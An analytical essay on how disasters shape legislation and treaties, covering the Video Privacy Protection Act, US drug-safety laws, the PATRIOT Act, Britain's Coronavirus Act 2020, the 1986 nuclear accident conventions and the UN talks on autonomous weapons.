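The legal link is weaker still, because the Seamen's Act did not bind American ships until November 1915 and the First World War kept the 1914 convention from taking effect as planned. The *Eastland*'s owners added the lifeboats before the new law required them, and gained a larger passenger licence as a result. The added boats probably made a dangerous ship somewhat worse, but the popular claim that the lifeboat law sank her goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody can show that she would have stayed upright without them.

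### What narrow rules are good for

Narrow rules have the advantage of being easy to check. A traveller can compare a bottle with the 100-millilitre limit, and an inspector can count the places in a lifeboat. Testing a ship's stability takes more skill, because someone has to move known weights across the deck and measure how far the ship leans. People can also tell in advance whether they are breaking a narrow rule, which is hard to do with the words "without authorization" in American computer-crime law. Finally, a narrow bill can pass quickly. If the senators had insisted in 1988 on protecting library records as well as video records, probably neither would have been protected that session.

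A rule modeled closely on the last disaster can work well. The ice patrol created after the *Titanic* sank watches one stretch of ocean for one hazard, and the US Coast Guard, which runs it, says that no ship heeding its warnings has struck an iceberg. Icebergs drift into the same waters every year, and the patrol doesn't affect where they go. Terrorists who read that airports screen shoes can hide the explosive somewhere else, so a narrow rule is much less useful against them.

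Defenders of narrow rules also say that legislators can extend them later. Courts did this for the video law. The streaming service Hulu argued that the Act's word "materials" meant physical objects, so a company that sent films over the internet was outside it. Judge Beeler, in *In re Hulu Privacy Litigation* (2012), rejected this. She read "similar audio visual materials" as referring to the content and not the method of delivery, and cited the Senate committee's concern with privacy as technology changed. The committee had given laser disks, open-reel films and an early interactive disc format as examples of similar materials, which suggested that it expected the technology to move on. (Hulu won the case in 2015 on a different ground, that it had not knowingly disclosed who watched what.)

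Congress has not passed the federal protection for library borrowers that it dropped in 1988, though most states have their own laws on library records. A judge could extend the video law because its text already contained an open category, but protecting library borrowers under federal law required another majority vote in Congress, where the FBI's objection could come up again.

Even an open category has limits. The cinema chain Landmark told Facebook which film Paul Osheske had bought a ticket for, where it was showing, and his Facebook ID number. In *Osheske v. Silver Cinemas Acquisition Company* (2025), Judge McKeown held that the Act does not apply to an ordinary trip to the cinema, and another federal appeals court agreed in a separate case. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *2025 Year In Review* (2026), the courts reasoned that cinema audiences can't pause or rewind a film, or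 watch it again without another ticket, so a cinema provides an experience rather than anything like a tape. That is a fair reading of the Act's wording, but from Osheske's point of view, Landmark revealed something close to what the clerk had revealed about Bork.

Extending an old law to a new technology can also lead to penalties that make little sense. The Act lets a court award at least $2,500 to each person whose records a company discloses. That is a modest sum when a shop discloses one customer's records, but a website that shared the viewing records of a million people could owe $2.5 billion. This helps explain why companies now fight over the Act's definitions. In *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, which the Supreme Court heard on 14 October 2026, a man who signed up for a sports site's newsletter says that Paramount told Facebook which videos he watched. Two appeals courts have held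 that a subscriber to any of a video provider's goods or services counts as a "consumer" under the Act, while two others have required the goods or services to be audiovisual. Paramount's lawyers say the Act only stops video rental shops from disclosing rental histories.

Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the oral argument favoured Salazar. In early December Canty, Mazzeo and Kuester (2026), in *High Court Arguments Signal Textualist Interpretation Of VPPA*, were still looking for signs of the outcome in the justices' questions. Whichever way the Court rules, the scope of an internet-wide privacy law will depend on what Congress wrote about people who rent tapes.

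### Testing a draft against other accidents

Drafters can look for this kind of gap before a bill passes. They can describe the harm without naming the product, place or culprit, then check the bill's wording against two plausible accidents that haven't happened, one involving a different product and one causing the same harm in a different way.

The harm behind the 1988 video law, described without reference to the product, is that a business or institution reveals what someone has chosen to watch or read. A librarian might give a reporter the list of books a nominee has borrowed, or a ticket agency might sell advertisers a list of who booked which film. Leahy's speech and the library provision show that Congress could easily have thought of such cases. The Act as passed covers neither, but a rule written around the harm would cover both.

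Taking out the product name can make a rule too broad, so the general version also needs checking against ordinary conduct. The wording above would stop a school librarian from telling a parent which books a six-year-old has at home, so it needs an exception. The test improves a rule's fit but doesn't make it more likely to pass, and this wording would also have revived the FBI's objection.

In a ship disaster, the harm is that people aboard die before help can reach them. A drafter in 1914 could have tested the law's wording against a liner that rolls over within minutes and a crowded steamer that capsizes at the dock. More lifeboats would do little in either case, and the second would have led the drafter to ask how extra weight on the top deck affects a ship. Both examples are easy to choose now because both happened. The *Empress of Ireland* sank four months after the conference, but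 the *Eastland*'s near-capsize in 1904 was already on record.

Legislators can keep some of the certainty of a narrow rule by stating the harm in general terms and listing known products or methods as examples. Drafters of a bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act can likewise name either a type of system or what it must not do. The 1988 committee came close to this method when it wrote "similar audio visual materials" and gave three examples, and those words let the Act reach streaming. But its general term still described a kind of product rather than a harm, so the Act did not cover cinemas.

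## National laws drafted before the disaster that passed them

In the weeks after a disaster, legislators have little time to check a bill against accidents that haven't happened. Writing the bill earlier would, in principle, solve that problem. Four well-known laws started as drafts or requests that predated the events that got them passed, and they turned out very differently.

### How lawmakers choose a draft

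On 13 September 2001, two days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Senate added a surveillance amendment to a spending bill following about half an hour of debate. Police already used court orders to record the numbers dialled from a telephone, and the amendment extended those orders to the internet. The Justice Department had asked for much the same change the year before.

Such a draft is usually held by the officials who would use its powers, or by a legislator who has worked on the subject for years. For example, in *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a history by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation says Carpenter documents how officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exploited opportunities to expand their influence. Campaign groups also write drafts, but they need a ministry or a committee member to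 take one up.

After a disaster, legislators usually ask the responsible department or committee for an existing draft rather than comparing competing ones. Lawyers have already reviewed that draft, and its sponsor knows which parts opponents will fight. It needs a plausible connection to the disaster, but nobody has to show that it would have prevented the disaster. An existing draft isn't always used. After the film *WarGames*, Congress passed over Senator Ribicoff's broad computer-crime bill and wrote a narrow one.

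Once a bill is moving, other departments and legislators try to attach their own waiting proposals to it, and sponsors drop provisions that could delay it. The resulting law can therefore differ a good deal from the draft.

### The Elixir deaths and the Act of 1938

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, examine what they call the tragedy narrative of regulation, the familiar account in which a shocking event leads to new rules. A standard example is the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The tragedy narrative competes with capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the firms it regulates.

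The bill that became the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act was more than four years old at the time of the 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings. The 1906 law then in force did not let the government review products before they went on sale. In June 1933 the Roosevelt administration sent Congress a replacement, known as the Tugwell bill after an assistant secretary of agriculture. Senator Royal Copeland, a doctor, sponsored it. According to the FDA's official history, *Part II*, the agency wanted legal standards for food, a ban on false claims for medicines, power over cosmetics and medical devices, clearer rights to inspect factories and control of advertising.

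Congress held four sets of hearings on successive versions of the bill between December 1933 and August 1935, the last spread over twelve days, according to Carpenter and Sin. In June 1936 a compromise collapsed over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that by 1937 most of the arguments were settled but the bill had stalled.

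That autumn the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and added raspberry flavour. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, notes that the firm released 240 gallons without toxicity tests, which the law did not require. In October doctors in Tulsa reported that patients were dying. FDA inspectors recovered almost all of the stock, but the few gallons that patients had taken killed 105 or 107 people, depending on the count. The inspectors had legal grounds to seize the product only because the name "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

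The pending bill would have made it easier to act against a dangerous drug once it was on sale, but it did not require firms to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Copeland introduced a separate bill with that requirement in December 1937, less than two months after the first reports, and Congress added it to the pending one. The resulting law required manufacturers to send the FDA an application with evidence of a new drug's safety. They could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180.

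President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the Tulsa reports. Even after the disaster, lawmakers spent part of the spring debating how far courts could review the FDA's food rules, which mattered to apple growers worried about limits on pesticide residues. In March, Congress gave control of most advertising to the Federal Trade Commission instead of the FDA.

The clause written in a few weeks changed the FDA more than anything in the five-year-old draft did. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the clause turned the agency from a policing body that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs into one that increasingly evaluated new drugs. But the clause might not have passed so easily on its own. It was added to a draft that had already been through committee, and most of the draft's opponents had been satisfied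 or worn down.

### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

The most famous success of the 1938 clause was the thalidomide case, which also led Congress to replace the clause. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer on the application, was not satisfied with the evidence of safety and kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. In November 1961 the drug's German maker withdrew it because it was causing severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children worldwide. Merrell had meanwhile given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, as the law allowed for drugs under investigation, and many of their patients didn't know the drug was experimental.

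Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill on medicines before Congress, and it was about prices. His antitrust subcommittee had held hearings on drug prices since December 1959, and in April 1961 he introduced the bill, which would have made drug companies license their patents to competitors after three years. It also required proof that a new drug worked, because Kefauver believed that patients were paying extra for patented variations that were no better than older medicines.

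By the summer of 1962 the Judiciary Committee had removed the patent provisions and weakened much of the rest. On 15 July the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and the bill became a response to thalidomide. President Kennedy asked for a stronger version. The Senate rejected Kefauver's attempt on the floor to restore compulsory licensing, but passed a stronger bill by 78 votes to none in August. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

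The best-known part of the new law required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Other parts addressed the disaster much more directly. The FDA now had to approve a drug before sale, so a company could no longer start selling one just because the agency had not objected in time. Researchers also generally had to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs.

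A clause poorly matched to the disaster that got it passed can still be a good one. Congress applied the effectiveness requirement to both new drugs and those introduced since 1938, and by 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 such older products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market. Critics replied that the number had begun falling before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. Kefauver had written the disputed clause for reasons other than the disaster. The price problem he first set out to address remained largely unchanged until 1984, when Congress made it much easier to sell generic copies.

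### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress had already rejected some of the surveillance powers it was asked for in September 2001. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider wiretapping powers, and Congress left most of them out of the antiterrorism law it passed in 1996. The Justice Department kept asking for changes, some of them plainly overdue. The rules on recording dialled numbers, for example, had been written for telephones. On 19 September 2001, the department, now under Attorney General John Ashcroft, gave congressional leaders a long list of old and new proposals and pressed for a vote within days.

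President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The House Judiciary Committee had rewritten the proposals and approved its version unanimously, but House leaders replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's, and the House voted on the new text the same day. Russ Feingold was the only senator to vote against the Act.

Some of the USA PATRIOT Act addressed failures exposed by the September 11 attacks. It made it easier for criminal investigators and intelligence officers to share information, and the 9/11 Commission later described poor sharing as one of the main faults. Other parts had much less to do with terrorism. Section 213 let police with a warrant search a home and tell the owner afterwards. In fiscal year 2013, fewer than 1 percent of requests for such warrants concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs.

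In those 45 days, opponents mostly won expiry dates. The administration had wanted permanent powers, but Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, was among those who insisted that some should lapse. Sixteen surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but not Section 213.

The expiry dates did force Congress to review the provisions. In March 2006, after a long series of hearings, it made fourteen of the sixteen permanent and set new dates for the other two. One of those two, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records. That May, the secret court that supervises intelligence surveillance approved using section 215 to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it knew of no case in which the programme had made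 a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Section 215 and the other temporary provision lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on renewing them. The expiry dates eventually worked, but the 2005–2006 review could not catch the bulk collection because the court approved it two months after the review ended.

### A flu bill for a coronavirus

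In October 2016 more than 950 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. One lesson was that the government would need to relax some legal requirements quickly. The health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the emergency planners in the Cabinet Office, then drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In its review of Cygnus, the UK Government (2023) calls this draft the "initial basis" of the Coronavirus Act 2020.

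The contents pages of the UK Government's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), dated 21 January 2020, list 22 clauses and seven schedules. The provisions were for a country where the disease has already spread and too few people are well enough to work. Retired nurses could return to the register, doctors would have less paperwork for deaths and cremations, and officials could release some prisoners early. The government could close schools, but no clause dealt with quarantine or banning gatherings. These omissions follow from Exercise Cygnus, which a minister told Parliament in October 2020 was not designed to consider other pandemics or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020).

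Ministers decided on 5 February to prepare an emergency bill. Hammond and Sweeney (2020), a 9 March paper in *Covid-19*, shows how officials adapted the draft. They asked every department to confirm that each measure was needed to prevent significant harm and required an Act of Parliament. They also asked what a coronavirus might require that influenza would not, and added powers to detain people who might be infectious, to stop gatherings and to suspend operations at ports.

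At the same time, departments put forward other provisions they had already drafted. The environment department wanted powers to demand data from food companies, which it had drafted for Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. The justice ministry offered clauses on video court hearings from the Prisons and Courts Bill of 2017, which had never passed. Its officials knew that Parliament and lawyers had objected to hearings held entirely by video, but wrote that the "concerns could be managed in the context of an emergency response". Few cases of relabelling are this well documented. The paper also says that the Act would expire after two years "to support the parliamentary handling", so officials offered the expiry date before anyone demanded it.

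The government introduced the Bill on 19 March and it became law on 25 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, both Houses completed their work on it in three sitting days. By then it had grown to 102 sections and 29 schedules, as Sinclair notes in an article for the Legal Action Group. It no longer included the clauses on early release from prison.

The Prime Minister announced the first lockdown on 23 March, while the Bill was still before Parliament, but the Act contained no power to order one. It allowed ministers to restrict gatherings, but ministers in England never used that power. On 26 March they ordered people to stay at home with regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and they relied on the 1984 Act for later lockdowns too. Parliament had added the relevant powers to it in 2008, a few years after the SARS outbreak. The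 legislation that mattered most against Covid-19 in England had therefore been in force for years.

The prepared clauses did more for hospitals, courts and employers. Nurses and other staff returned under emergency registration, and the Treasury based its furlough scheme, which paid part of the wages of workers sent home, on a section that nobody had foreseen in the influenza draft. Several other powers went unused:

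- Ministers never used the powers over ports or food-company data.
- They never brought into force a right to take leave from work to volunteer in health and social care.
- They never switched on the relaxation of mental health safeguards in England, and repealed it early.
- Only eight English councils, out of about 150, used the clause that let them cut back their duties to assess and meet people's care needs.

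Planners for a worst case expect to hold some emergency powers in reserve, so an unused power isn't necessarily a mistake. The gatherings power is harder to defend, because the emergency it was written for happened and ministers used another law instead.

The Coronavirus Act's power to detain "potentially infectious" people caused injustice. The Independent's *All 270 charges brought under Coronavirus Act wrongful, official review finds* explains that officials drew up the Act when the threat seemed to come mainly from abroad. Police then used the power against people who were simply outdoors. Three days after the Act passed, officers arrested a woman at Newcastle station, and a court fined her £660 for an offence she could not have committed. The Crown Prosecution Service's first review of such cases found that police had brought all 44 wrongly, because there was no evidence that the people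 charged were potentially infectious, as The Justice Gap's *CPS review finds all prosecutions under the Coronavirus Act unlawful* reported.

The CPS's *Coronavirus review findings, March-August 2021* shows that all 295 cases completed under the Coronavirus Act between March 2020 and August 2021 were wrongly charged. Under the lockdown regulations, 445 of 2,098 cases were wrongly charged, or 21 percent. The CPS reviewed every case under the Act, but under the regulations it reviewed only those in which the defendant had pleaded not guilty, so 21 percent probably isn't the error rate for all cases under the regulations.

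Ministers' third option was the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations at once. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days unless ministers renew them. Official guidance said that ministers must use a fast-tracked bill instead if there was time to pass one, and on 2 March they concluded that there was. The draft influenza bill presumably saved some of the time needed. If so, it helped to rule out the statute with the strictest checks. Ministers then imposed most restrictions through regulations that Parliament usually debated only after they had taken effect. Officials also had political reasons to avoid the 2004 Act, and warned the Prime Minister in a briefing that using it would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip". The Inquiry did not reach a conclusion on which law would have been better.

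### What the drafts improved

| Law | Draft and event | Speed | Fit with the event | Scrutiny | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Bill of June 1933; Elixir deaths of autumn 1937 | 257 days from the first reports | Close, but only because of a clause added afterwards | Four sets of public hearings before the event | Congress strengthened it in 1962 |
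| Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 1962 | Bill of April 1961; thalidomide news of July 1962 | 87 days from the news | Good on drug trials, poor on effectiveness | Long public hearings, mostly on prices | Congress eased the way for generic drugs in 1984 |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Requests from the 1990s; attacks of 11 September 2001 | 45 days from the attacks | Good on sharing information, poor on delayed-notice searches | Few hearings; leaders replaced the House committee's bill | Congress revised it in 2006 and 2015; two powers lapsed in 2020 |
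| Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Influenza draft of 21 January 2020; pandemic | 49 days from the decision to prepare a bill, 6 from its introduction | Good on staffing, poor on stopping infection | Confidential draft; three sitting days in Parliament | Most temporary powers expired by March 2022 |

Across the four cases, the age of the draft doesn't predict how quickly it became law. The oldest bill took longest to pass after its event. Legislators moved fastest when they feared that the next attack or wave of infection was weeks away, and more slowly when inspectors had already recovered the poison. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 was also slow, passing nearly seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill despite fourteen years of earlier argument. A prepared text can still save time, as people usually expect. Clara Swinson, the senior health official who oversaw pandemic planning, told the Inquiry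 that the influenza draft played a key role in leaving enough time to pass the Coronavirus Bill, which seems right for a law of 102 sections.

Preparation helped more with reaching agreement. By 1937 industry and the FDA had settled most of their disputes over the food and drug bill. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments had worked on the influenza draft, so they quickly consented to the 2020 Bill. Preparation also helped with technical matters, such as who may sign a death certificate, where a hurried drafter could easily leave a gap.

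Having a draft ready did little to help lawmakers anticipate the disaster. Each draft reflected the problem its holder had been working on, whether that was drug labels, drug prices, wiretaps or influenza. When the disaster was different, the result depended on whether somebody noticed in time. Copeland saw that his own bill would not have kept the Elixir off the shelves, and he had more than six months to repair it. British officials also checked their draft against the event in March 2020 and added the gatherings power, but they left out the measure that ministers turned to a fortnight later.

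An early draft does not by itself bring more scrutiny either. Manufacturers, women's groups and journalists argued publicly over the food and drug bill for four years, whereas the influenza bill stayed inside government. Hammond and Sweeney's paper shows that in March 2020 the officials responsible for insuring health workers against negligence claims still couldn't discuss their clause with insurers or doctors' defence organisations, because the text was confidential. Parliament then had three days to consider the bill. Once the Act was in force, the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers, but could only keep or reject them all together.

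Writing a law was also easier than the rest of the preparation. The plan for how the whole government would run a pandemic response was scheduled last in the work that followed Exercise Cygnus, and officials paused it to prepare for a no-deal exit from the European Union. The minister who praised the influenza bill in October 2020 said the government had acted on all 22 lessons of the exercise, but the government's own review found that it had fully dealt with eight. In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2026) said it had since drafted such a plan for each catastrophic risk.

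Provisions drafted before an emergency and passed during it can also remain law after it ends. Most of the Coronavirus Act is no longer in force, but in 2022 Parliament made wider use of video hearings permanent, five years after the bill that first proposed it failed. Courts had by then used the method for two years, so Parliament had better evidence than in 2017. Even so, the ministry got the change it wanted as a result of the pandemic.

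### Drafts that no event revived

People know about these four drafts because they became law. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term and pass a few hundred. Most of the rest are forgotten, including many whose sponsors were hoping for an opportunity like Kefauver's. Government drafts are even harder to find. The January 2020 text is public because the Inquiry published it. If the new virus had stayed in China, the influenza bill would probably still be in a departmental file, along with the measures that British planners considered in 2011 and left out.

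Estimating how much a ready draft helps requires counting the drafts that never passed. Suppose a field has 50 drafts waiting, disasters make 20 of them relevant, and legislators pass 4. A draft then has a 20 percent chance of passing after a relevant disaster and an 8 percent chance overall. Someone who studies only the 4 laws would find a draft behind each one and might conclude that ready drafts usually succeed. Measuring the advantage of having a draft also requires counting the disasters for which no draft existed. If 3 of 20 such disasters led to a law, the rate without a draft was 15 percent, and the advantage of having one is only five percentage points.

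Even that comparison would overstate the value of preparation, because people write drafts where a problem already has experts, money and a sympathetic committee, and such fields might get their laws anyway. The bias can run the other way for quality. If legislators tend to reject the drafts that fit an event worst, the ones they pass will look better than the typical available draft.

The surveillance proposals of the 1990s come closest to a natural experiment, because Congress considered much the same requests after two attacks. It refused most of them after the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and accepted them after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000. The proposals were ready both times, so readiness can't explain the difference. The scale of the second attack, the fear of another and a change of administration might all help explain it.

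A better study would begin with the drafts. A researcher could list every bill on a subject such as drug safety or wiretapping that legislators introduced over several decades, mark the disasters that made each one relevant, and then see which passed and in what form. Congress's records would allow this for introduced bills, but not for drafts that stayed inside departments, as the influenza bill did for three years.

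## Treaties drafted before and after disasters

A treaty binds only the countries that agree to it, whereas an act of Congress applies to the whole country even if some members voted against it. A disaster in one country can therefore alarm people in many others without giving them any power over the place where the next one may happen.

### Consent, consensus and control of the site

The state where a disaster happened often has the most to lose from a new rule, and its agreement matters most. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, a treaty on nuclear accidents would have had little point without the Soviet Union. Congress, by contrast, did not need the oil companies' consent to legislate after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

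Many international bodies also decide by consensus, which means that a text passes if no state formally objects. If each state at a conference is 99 percent likely to accept a text and decides independently, the chance that none objects is 0.99 to the power of the number of states, or about 54 percent for 62 states and 28 percent for 128. A majority vote would pass the same text almost every time. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because states influence one another and few like to block a text alone. Still, one determined objector can demand changes, so drafters often write the text to satisfy the most reluctant state.

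The government also controls the accident site, so it can keep foreign investigators out and keep the accident secret. The outside world learned of Chernobyl because workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation on 28 April, two days after the explosion. Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it.

After states agree on a treaty's text, most governments still have to ratify it, often by winning a vote at home after the alarm has passed. Algeria signed the convention on notifying nuclear accidents in September 1987 and ratified it in January 2004, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Other events can also intervene during the delay, as the First World War did with the 1914 convention on safety at sea.

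### Two conventions in five months

Specialists were worried about nuclear emergencies years before Chernobyl. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear power and checks that states don't divert material to weapons, sent governments a questionnaire. Of the 56 that replied, 44 said they might need outside help with a major radiation accident. That summer a group of experts recommended writing standard terms that states could copy into agreements with each other or accept on the spot in an emergency.

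The IAEA then issued two sets of non-binding guidelines. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered one country sending help to another. *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered warning neighbouring countries, and American and Soviet experts both took part in the meeting that drafted it.

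On 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to have government experts draft two binding agreements. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states met from 21 July to 15 August and adopted both texts by consensus. The IAEA's General Conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that there was no formal vote.

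The Convention on Early Notification took effect on 27 October. It needed the consent of only three states, which the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lists as Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway. Denmark and Norway had no nuclear power plants. The Convention on Assistance took effect the following February.

Much of the wording in the two conventions matches the guidelines. The preamble to the assistance convention even mentions the IAEA's work on them.

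| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give warning | Neighbouring states that choose to make an agreement | Any state that joins and has an accident that may affect another state |
| What to report | An actual or possible release that might cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance" | Almost the same words, plus a list of facilities and activities |
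| Practical trigger | The plant's plan alerts local authorities, and its emergency planning zone crosses the border | None |
| Facts to send | Facility, time, type of accident, release, weather, monitoring results, protective measures | The same, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
| Joint planning | Shared plans, exercises, compatible protective measures, monitoring teams that cross borders | States "may consider" making further agreements |
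| Duty to send help | None | None, but a state must promptly answer a request |
| Control of the helpers | The requesting state has overall control, and helpers run their own team | The same |
| Cost of help | The requesting state pays unless the two agree otherwise | The same, but the helper may offer help free |
| Claims against helpers | The requesting state deals with them | Broadly the same, except for wilful misconduct, and states may opt out |
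| Disputes over assistance | Any party can demand arbitration | After a year, any party can demand arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice, and states may opt out |

The conventions mostly changed "should" to "shall", but they let states opt out of provisions that might cost them money or lead to court cases against them. On the day the experts adopted the texts, France's expert reserved the right to use these opt-outs.

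### What the states left out

The hardest argument was over whether to cover nuclear weapons. The notification convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes reactors on warships, but its list of facilities and activities leaves out weapons and weapons tests. A group of countries that included France, India, Iran and Japan proposed covering every nuclear accident, and Iran separately proposed naming weapons in the text. The American expert told the final meeting that until the day before, he had been instructed to oppose any coverage of weapons, explicit or implicit, for national security reasons.

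On the last day the chairman found a compromise, a new Article 3 under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list. The American expert said that his government would voluntarily report every accident that might have effects across a border. The British and Chinese experts said that theirs would report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and the Soviet expert indicated much the same. Iran's expert, who had earlier said he would block the text, let it pass. In September the conference rejected further attempts to make reporting of weapons accidents compulsory.

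States also left the reporting threshold vague. A government must report a release that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", but the convention sets no radiation level. Italy's expert objected that the state where the accident happened would judge for itself whether the release would cross a border and whether it mattered there. He said he could not join a consensus on this point. The group still recorded a consensus because Italy reserved its position instead of blocking the text.

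Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a test that outsiders could check more easily, covering any release that led a government to take emergency measures to protect its own people. The Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town next to the Chernobyl plant, on 27 April, so this test would have required a warning at least a day before the Swedes detected anything.

The trigger in the 1985 guidelines would not have helped Sweden. It depended on a planning zone crossing a border, and those zones usually extend for tens of kilometres, while Forsmark is more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. The experts who wrote the trigger were thinking of accidents near a border. In 1986 the drafters dropped it but did not replace it with one that suited an accident like Chernobyl.

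The vague threshold mattered in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts reaching other European countries were too small to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report a release even if one had occurred.

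The conventions also left out most of the joint planning covered in a chapter of the 1985 guidelines. Iran's expert suggested a clause encouraging neighbours to plan together for emergencies, and offered to remove the word "emergency" when some delegations disliked it. The American expert still objected, and Iran withdrew the proposal. Sweden's expert expected countries to settle such details, including "well-defined trigger levels", in later agreements with their neighbours.

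### Preventing accidents took longer

Both 1986 conventions deal with what happens after an accident. States had no agreed text on how safely a government must run its reactors, and many regarded reactor safety as a domestic matter. The IAEA's safety standards were voluntary.

An IAEA conference called for a binding agreement in September 1991, and experts began drafting it the next year. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it took effect in October 1996. It applies only to civil nuclear power plants on land. Member states must have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, assess the safety of their plants, and report roughly every three years to a meeting where other members question them. The convention sets few technical limits and no penalties.

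The lack of a text probably accounts for part of the delay, but the subject was also harder. Warning a neighbour takes little effort, while a rule on reactor design could force a country to rebuild or close its plants. The politics also changed when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Western governments became much more worried about the Soviet-built reactors in eastern Europe, and the governments there needed Western money and advice.

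Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. That September the IAEA adopted a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require states to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that caused long-term contamination of the surrounding land. States would also have to apply these aims to existing plants, which was the most expensive requirement.

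In 2014 the convention's members voted to send the proposal to a special conference. The United States, which had about a hundred reactors, opposed it. The conference met in Vienna in February 2015 and concluded that it could not reach consensus. The members instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. The declaration states a similar aim for new plants but calls only for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing ones.

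Under the convention's rules, two-thirds of all members could have adopted the amendment without consensus. But it would have bound only the states that ratified it, and only after three-quarters of the members had done so. Outvoting the countries with the most reactors would therefore have achieved little. The European Union, which can bind its members by a weighted majority vote, had already put a similar aim into law in July 2014.

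### A draft with no disaster behind it

The talks on autonomous weapons have reached the drafting stage without a disaster to prompt them. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. In 2013 its members agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one.

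Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group began work in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. A review conference in 2021 could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. In November 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by 2026, without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair then circulated a draft, the "rolling text", and revised it after each round of talks. The draft would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and require human judgement and control over others.

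UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance* reported that in August he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated a joint appeal for prohibitions and restrictions. They did not ask for a ban on all such weapons. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules.

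Their proposal failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus. Campaigners said that most countries supported work towards a new treaty and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

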